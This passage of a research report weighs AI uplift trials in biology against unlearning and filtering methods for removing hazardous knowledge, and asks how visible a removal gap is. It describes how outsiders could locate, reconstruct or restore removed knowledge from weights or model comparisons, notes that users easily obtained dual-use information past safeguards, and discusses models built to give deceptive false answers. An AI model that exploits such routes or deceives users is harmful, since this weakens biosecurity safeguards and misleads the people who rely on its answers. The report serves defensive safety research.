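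In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with the internet alone. The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers told everyone what to achieve and gave them a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The internet group therefore resembled outsiders who already know the target and have the open literature, and 71 of its 76 members still failed. This is the best evidence that the fourth premise is weak for novices.

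The AI models did provide some help. The group that had them got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

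Earlier trials had also found little benefit, but they were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists three that found either no significant improvement or no evidence of any. One involved 15 teams, another 30 experts, and the third 8 people working in a laboratory.

One explanation for these results is that novices lack hands-on skill, which no text can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the explanation. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the notebooks and AI conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 volunteers with AI as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had also requested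 wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 made a last attempt that could have worked.

Of the 60 volunteers who requested materials, 31 had a plan that could not succeed, often because the AI had given them bad advice. The success rate for the practical work was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). Better information might have helped some of the 31, though they might still have failed in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the AI's mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current models could help.

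Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that people who work on biosecurity rely too heavily on novices' inexperience as a safeguard. They write that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Hong and colleagues' volunteers had eight weeks and mostly failed, so learning the separate techniques is evidently not enough. But Jia and colleagues also point out that some so-called tacit knowledge is written down and just hard to find. A pointer to the gap could help someone find that kind of knowledge, but it wouldn't teach manual skill.

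Information made a much larger difference when the work was entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert results. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice problems. It also didn't test whether people could use the answers they found.

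One of the eight sets comes close to testing how much a pointer helps. For an expert-level virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper it was based on. They believe this probably reduced the advantage of having AI, because participants without AI no longer had to find the key source themselves. If so, part of what AI gives a novice is the location of the right document, and a sufficiently precise gap could provide some of the same help. But the researchers didn't run the problem without the paper, so they couldn't measure how much the pointer helped.

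Safeguards also left few gaps for these participants to notice. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the mid-2025 commercial models they used. Developers have since added stronger filters. No published trial has measured how much time scientists from neighbouring fields save when they are told exactly where a gap lies.

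## How removal can be designed to reveal less

Nobody has yet measured how much a visible gap in a model would help someone. Developers can still compare removal methods by how much each reveals and what drawbacks it has. Most choices that make a gap harder to find also remove useful knowledge from the model or mislead its users.

### Two goals for removal

Au and colleagues propose that an altered model should have what they call behavioural indistinguishability, meaning that someone who sees only its outputs cannot reliably tell whether a question falls inside or outside the removed region. An evaluator can measure this by showing an observer two replies, one to a question inside that region and one to an ordinary question, and asking which is which. If the observer is right only half the time, the model has the property, at least against that observer.

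Researchers have usually pursued a different goal, which is to match a model that never trained on the material. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the standard definition. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training method and U the unlearning method. For every set R of possible models:

P(A(D without S) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(U(A(D), S, D) is in R) + δ

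The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. It has the same form as the inequality for differential privacy, with a small extra allowance δ, but it compares an altered model with a retrained one instead of comparing two databases.

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that this definition works for deleting particular examples but not for removing a concept. In their illustration, the forget set contains a star and two circles. A model retrained without them still recognises circles, because the remaining training data contains many others. To remove the concept, a developer would have to find every example of it, which may not be possible. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, add that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content they never explicitly trained on. They prefer guarantees about a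 model's outputs, even if it trained on the material.

With hazardous knowledge, imitating a model that never learned the material can also conflict with hiding what was removed, because a perfect imitation of a model trained without virology has the same visible gap. Even without that conflict, a model that has lost an answer must reply with something else, so an observer who can check the replies will find the gap. Trying to hide the removal therefore makes sense only against people who can't check. People who can check a reply often have the removed information already, which makes this limit less serious.

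### Why there is no guarantee yet

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a model, but a hazardous subject is covered in many documents. Li and colleagues' forget set for biology has 24,453. The limits for each document, called ε, add up, so keeping the total at 1 would require an ε of about 0.00004 per document. The same total would apply to any other group of 24,453 documents, so the model could learn almost nothing about harmless subjects of that size either. As *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out, differential privacy also has to be applied during training, so it can't be added to a model that is already deployed.

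Researchers have therefore aimed for a narrower guarantee called certified unlearning, which requires only the inequality above. In *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) explain that certified unlearning can work with less random noise because it has to hide what the developer removed but not what remains. They show this for several standard problems in statistics and machine learning, not for large language models.

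Most certificates rest on mathematical assumptions that large neural networks don't satisfy. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested several methods on images and Shakespeare's text. The two certified methods passed, but the audit often showed that the true ε for the uncertified ones was above 50 or 60, which is no protection, since e^50 is more than a billion trillion. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) call noise-based certified unlearning impractical in its current form because the noise ruins the model's accuracy. Their fix worked, but they tested it on image classification.

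*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that a method that uses only the trained model and the forget set can't, in general, provide both a strong guarantee and a useful model. Different training sets can produce nearly the same model, yet produce very different models when the same documents are left out of each. Without the remaining documents, the method can't determine which of those models to match. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) offers a guarantee about a model's behaviour, but only on average, so a few removed items may still be identifiable.

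Even a perfect certificate would not hide the target. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' proof implies that if two developers remove different documents and the same documents remain, the resulting models are hard to tell apart. With an ε of 0.1, an observer who starts out 50% confident about which of two sets was removed can become at most 55% confident. But if two developers start with all of biology, and one removes virology while the other removes toxicology, different documents remain. The certificate doesn't limit how much those two models can differ, and an outsider would look for that difference.

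### One secret recipe

Suppose a model can accurately repeat all 240 recipes in a cookbook, which has 12 chapters of 20 recipes each. The bakery that owns the plum cake recipe wants the model to stop giving it out. A user has the book's contents page and asks the model for each recipe by name.

If the developer trains the model to refuse only the plum cake recipe, a user who asks for all 240 recipes gets 239 and one refusal. The user then knows which recipe is secret but still doesn't have it.

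The developer could instead announce that the model doesn't give cake recipes, and make it refuse to give any of the 20. The refusals then only confirm the announcement. A user who suspects that one of the recipes is secret has only a one in 20 chance of guessing which, but everyone loses the 19 harmless recipes.

With filtering, the developer deletes the recipe from the training data and trains the model again. If a user asks for the plum cake recipe, the new model will probably make one up from what it knows about other cakes. A user with only the contents page has little reason to doubt it.

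| Observer | Refusing one recipe | Refusing all 20 cakes by a public rule | Filtering out one recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with the contents page | Learns which recipe is secret | Learns only what the developer announced | Probably learns nothing |
| User who owns the printed book | Learns that a recipe they own is secret | Learns only what the developer announced | Notices that the model gets one recipe wrong |
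| Someone with the released weights | May recover the recipe | May recover all 20 recipes | Finds no recipe to recover |
| Someone who also has the original model | Gets the recipe and knows it is the secret one | Gets all 20 recipes but not which is secret | Gets the recipe and can see that it is the one missing |

Filtering does best in most rows, but the example makes it look better than it would in practice. The developer has to find every copy of the recipe, including those on other people's blogs. Removing one recipe also leaves only a tiny gap in what the model knows, and hazardous knowledge is more like a whole chapter of a cookbook. If the developer filtered out all writing about cakes, the model's attempts at a cake might be bad enough for any home baker to notice.

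### Broad rules and decoys

A wide boundary protects the target only if the boundary doesn't depend on where the target is. The extra refusals in Au and colleagues' experiments did not hide the removed name, because they were side effects that clustered around it. A public rule such as "no cake recipes" treats all cakes alike and, like a simulatable refusal, lets users predict every refusal.

The choice of rule can still be a clue, since a developer who excludes a whole subject presumably has a reason. This matters less when the reason is common knowledge, as with the viruses missing from Evo 2. A broad rule also excludes harmless knowledge, sometimes a lot of it, as Claude Fable 5's original block on biology showed. A broad public rule is still the best-supported way to avoid pointing at something specific, because it doesn't rely on outsiders failing to notice the removal.

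Statistical agencies blank out harmless cells to disguise which ones are sensitive, and a developer could similarly remove harmless knowledge. In the cookbook, the model could refuse the plum cake and 19 recipes chosen at random. A user who finds all 20 refusals again has a one in 20 chance of guessing the secret, and no longer knows that it's a cake. But the chance is that low only if all 20 recipes seem equally likely to be secret. If the plum cake is the bakery's most famous product, and the user thinks it ten times as likely to be secret as any other recipe, the chance rises to about 34%.

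The developer also has to keep the same decoys from one version of the model to the next. Suppose the next version refuses the plum cake and 19 decoys newly chosen at random. On average, about 1.5 decoys will appear in both versions (19 × 19 / 239), so a user who compares them will typically have two or three candidates left. After a third version, the plum cake is probably the only recipe that the model has refused every time.

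None of the experiments on altered models tested removing decoys alongside the real target. When Au and colleagues removed two names, their observer ranked both above all the others, so an outsider would probably still find the real target but be unable to tell it from a decoy. The accidental gaps that unlearning leaves in nearby knowledge hide the target poorly because they still reveal the general subject. Decoys far from the target would hide it better, but they would take knowledge away from people in unrelated fields who pose no risk, and few developers seem likely to do that on purpose.

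### Filtering before training

Filtering training data prevents content leakage better than the alternatives and leaves no later edit for people with access to the weights to find. It can also take little computing power. The classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline used less than 1% as much as training did.

Deciding what to discard is the hard part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels for enormous collections of text as a critical challenge, and Rathi and Radford note that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Mistakes are also hard to correct. Anthropic could redraw Fable 5's boundary in two months because separate classifiers enforced it, but a developer would have to train a model further or start again to restore knowledge that a filter had removed.

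Developers can make filtering more durable by also training against the removed subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. In some models, they also interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. The table gives results for their largest models, which have about a billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts correct answers, and the first three columns show how much higher it was than for an unfiltered model.

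| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Medical text needed to undo the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering and suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the removal about 20 times as hard to undo, which Glarou and Jaggi measured by how well the model predicted medical papers. Undoing it was still easy, since it took only 2 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text the model had trained on. Suppression also lowered the model's performance much further in medicine but only slightly further in biology. Glarou and Jaggi did not test whether an outsider could spot the gap, but a larger contrast with neighbouring subjects should make that easier. A developer may therefore have to accept a more noticeable gap to make the removal harder to undo.

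### Keeping the original private

A developer who never releases the original model prevents before-and-after comparisons and avoids distributing the hazardous knowledge. *TRACE* (2026) reports using such a comparison to reconstruct removed text from the two sets of weights, without any prior knowledge of that text.

This protection doesn't affect ordinary users, but it prevents researchers from comparing the two versions, as they can with O'Brien and colleagues' models. Those models were too weak to be much of a danger, and releasing both versions of a frontier model would be harder to defend. Developers also have to protect old versions from theft, because they keep them for audits and in case they need to reverse a change.

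### Ignorance and false answers

A gap attracts less attention if it looks like something the model never learned. Of the methods Au and colleagues tested, LUNAR came closest to this, but it didn't hide the target. A gap can pass for ordinary ignorance only where such ignorance is normal, so a missing subject will probably stand out more as models improve and have fewer ordinary gaps.

Au and colleagues expect that varying the wording of refusals would do little to hide what was removed, because an observer can recognise a refusal by its meaning and combine evidence from many replies.

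Plausible false answers hide the target much better, as they did in Deepak and colleagues' experiment. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) tried a different method in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*. Their system drafts each answer with the original model, then checks whether that model gives the draft a much higher probability than the unlearned model does. If so, the draft probably contains removed material, so the system discards it and writes another without the revealing words.

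Tiwary and colleagues tested this with eleven unlearning methods. Before the change, an observer who compared a reply to a question about removed knowledge with another reply could tell which was which 60% to 87% of the time, depending on the method. Afterwards the range was 61% to 65%. The worst methods improved greatly, but the best did not improve. An observer who is right 65% of the time on a single pair would still be right about 94% of the time by going with the majority result from 25 independent pairs.

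The system has other drawbacks. In a test on news articles, where the removed and retained material overlapped heavily, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Hazardous biology overlaps heavily with ordinary biology, so removing it seems likely to cause a similar loss. The original model also writes every answer and still contains the material it is supposed to have lost, so only the check keeps that material from users. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights might be able to extract the hidden material, which rules the method out for open-weight models.

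The larger objection to false answers is that they deceive people, including those who need the truth for their work, such as doctors and nurses using a medical database. Users who learn that a model is sometimes designed to mislead them also have less reason to trust its other answers. Developers seem to take these objections seriously, since Anthropic soon dropped the silent safeguard in Fable 5.

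A model trained on filtered data may give false answers, but its developer didn't train it to deceive anyone and can train it to admit when it doesn't know. This would make the gap in its knowledge easier to find. For broad subjects that everyone knows to be dangerous, honesty is still the better choice, because an outsider learns little from finding the gap. The case for concealment is stronger when the target is one narrow item that outsiders couldn't have guessed, but even then the model can protect it without lying, by refusing under a rule that covers a broader subject.

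### Separate access for researchers

Broad rules do the most harm to people who need the knowledge for their work. A developer can reduce this harm by giving vetted researchers a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. The developer can then keep the public model's rules broad, without having to narrow them to the most dangerous material to meet virologists' needs.

The arrangement moves the risk to the vetting process, because anyone who steals an approved user's access can compare the two models.

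Anthropic's two products differ only in their safeguards, but researchers are looking for ways to separate the knowledge itself. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) describes a retrieval model with a detachable part. The developer keeps that part and releases the core, which never depends on the removed data. Anyone with both parts has the full capability. The core's independence from the data is guaranteed only if the model is built this way from the start, and separating the parts of an existing model did not work. Nobody has shown that the approach would keep a whole dangerous field out of a frontier language model.

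### Categories, methods or items

Outside auditors need to know what a developer removed to judge whether it removed the right things. But a precise list would be a better guide to dangerous knowledge than anything outsiders have inferred from a model's answers. The dispute over disclosure is therefore about both how much detail to publish and who should see the rest.

Developers mostly publish broad categories of risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. These categories reveal almost nothing about what was removed, but they are too vague for an auditor to check. Regulation hasn't yet led to much more detail, since the summary of training content that OpenAI wrote for the EU's AI Act is at least as vague.

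Describing how a filter works would be more useful than only disclosing that it exists, but O'Brien and colleagues found no developer that did so in detail. Without a description, outside researchers can't learn from a filter or notice that it is bad. Mistakes are especially hard to find when the filter is applied to training data, because users aren't told what the model never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described the subjects, method and results of their own filtering experiment. Neither publication seems to have told outsiders much about which facts are dangerous. But if a developer publishes both its training data and its complete filter, someone could run the filter and see what it discards, which would reveal almost as much as a list. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so they could safely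 say more about their methods than they do. They could also publish the filtering rule but keep its exact threshold secret, as statistical agencies are advised to do.

WMDP shares its biology forget set only with people who register for it, and it withholds its most sensitive test questions altogether. This seems a reasonable model for developers to follow for lists of removed items. Auditors need to see examples of what a filter removed and what it missed, but they can do so under an agreement that keeps the examples private.

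Even these auditors would need to test the model as well as examine documents. Alkhatib and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can fabricate a convincing training history that omits data the model was trained on. Under Tiwary and colleagues' approach, the developer, who has both versions of the model, can show auditors that the probabilities changed for the removed material and stayed the same for the rest, while users see only the final answers. When someone has asked for their own data to be deleted, the developer can show that person the evidence without revealing anything new. No one is in that position for hazardous knowledge, so a trusted auditor would have to review the evidence instead.

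### What to test besides the answer

Barez and colleagues list five things to evaluate in unlearning: whether it covers other phrasings, whether harmless abilities survive, how much computation it takes, whether it resists attacks that extract training data, and whether the removed knowledge is hard to restore. A model could do well on all five and still make it obvious what was removed, so evaluators should also test for that directly.

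They could do this by giving an observer realistic access and scoring the observer's guesses about what the developer removed. The results would depend on the details:

- Some of the models should have nothing removed. Otherwise the observer knows that there is something to find, which makes false alarms less of a problem than they would be in practice.
- The score should count wrong guesses as well as right ones, because a long list that happens to include the target may be of little use.
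- The observer's guesses should be compared with those of someone who has read only the developer's public categories. If the two do equally well, the gaps have added nothing.
- Separate tests should cover people with text only, with word probabilities, with the weights and with an earlier version, since success varied so much between these groups.

Evaluators also need to test harmless questions close to the removed subject. Broad exams can miss severe damage there, which harms users and helps outsiders identify the subject. Ideally, evaluators would also measure whether a correct guess about what was removed saves anyone time, by comparing people who receive it with people who know only the announced category. They could run this test with a harmless stand-in such as medicine.

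Tests of whether the knowledge is gone also need more variety. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends trying several ways to get the same information from the model instead of using one fixed set of questions. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that passing such tests supports a claim of removal only for the methods and conditions tested.

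*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that no fixed procedure can certify, by asking a finite number of questions, that a skill is gone for every possible input. In a demonstration on a tiny network, 40,401 evenly spaced tests and 300 random ones all indicated that the removal had succeeded. A program that analysed the network's weights then found a narrow band of inputs, between two rows of tests, where the skill survived.

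For small networks, Uddin and colleagues can replace testing with a proof that covers every input in a region. But the proof requires an exact definition of the skill, and they acknowledge that real harms may not have one. "Materially helps someone make a biological weapon" is harder to define precisely than "gives the plum cake recipe" because it depends on who is asking and what they already know.
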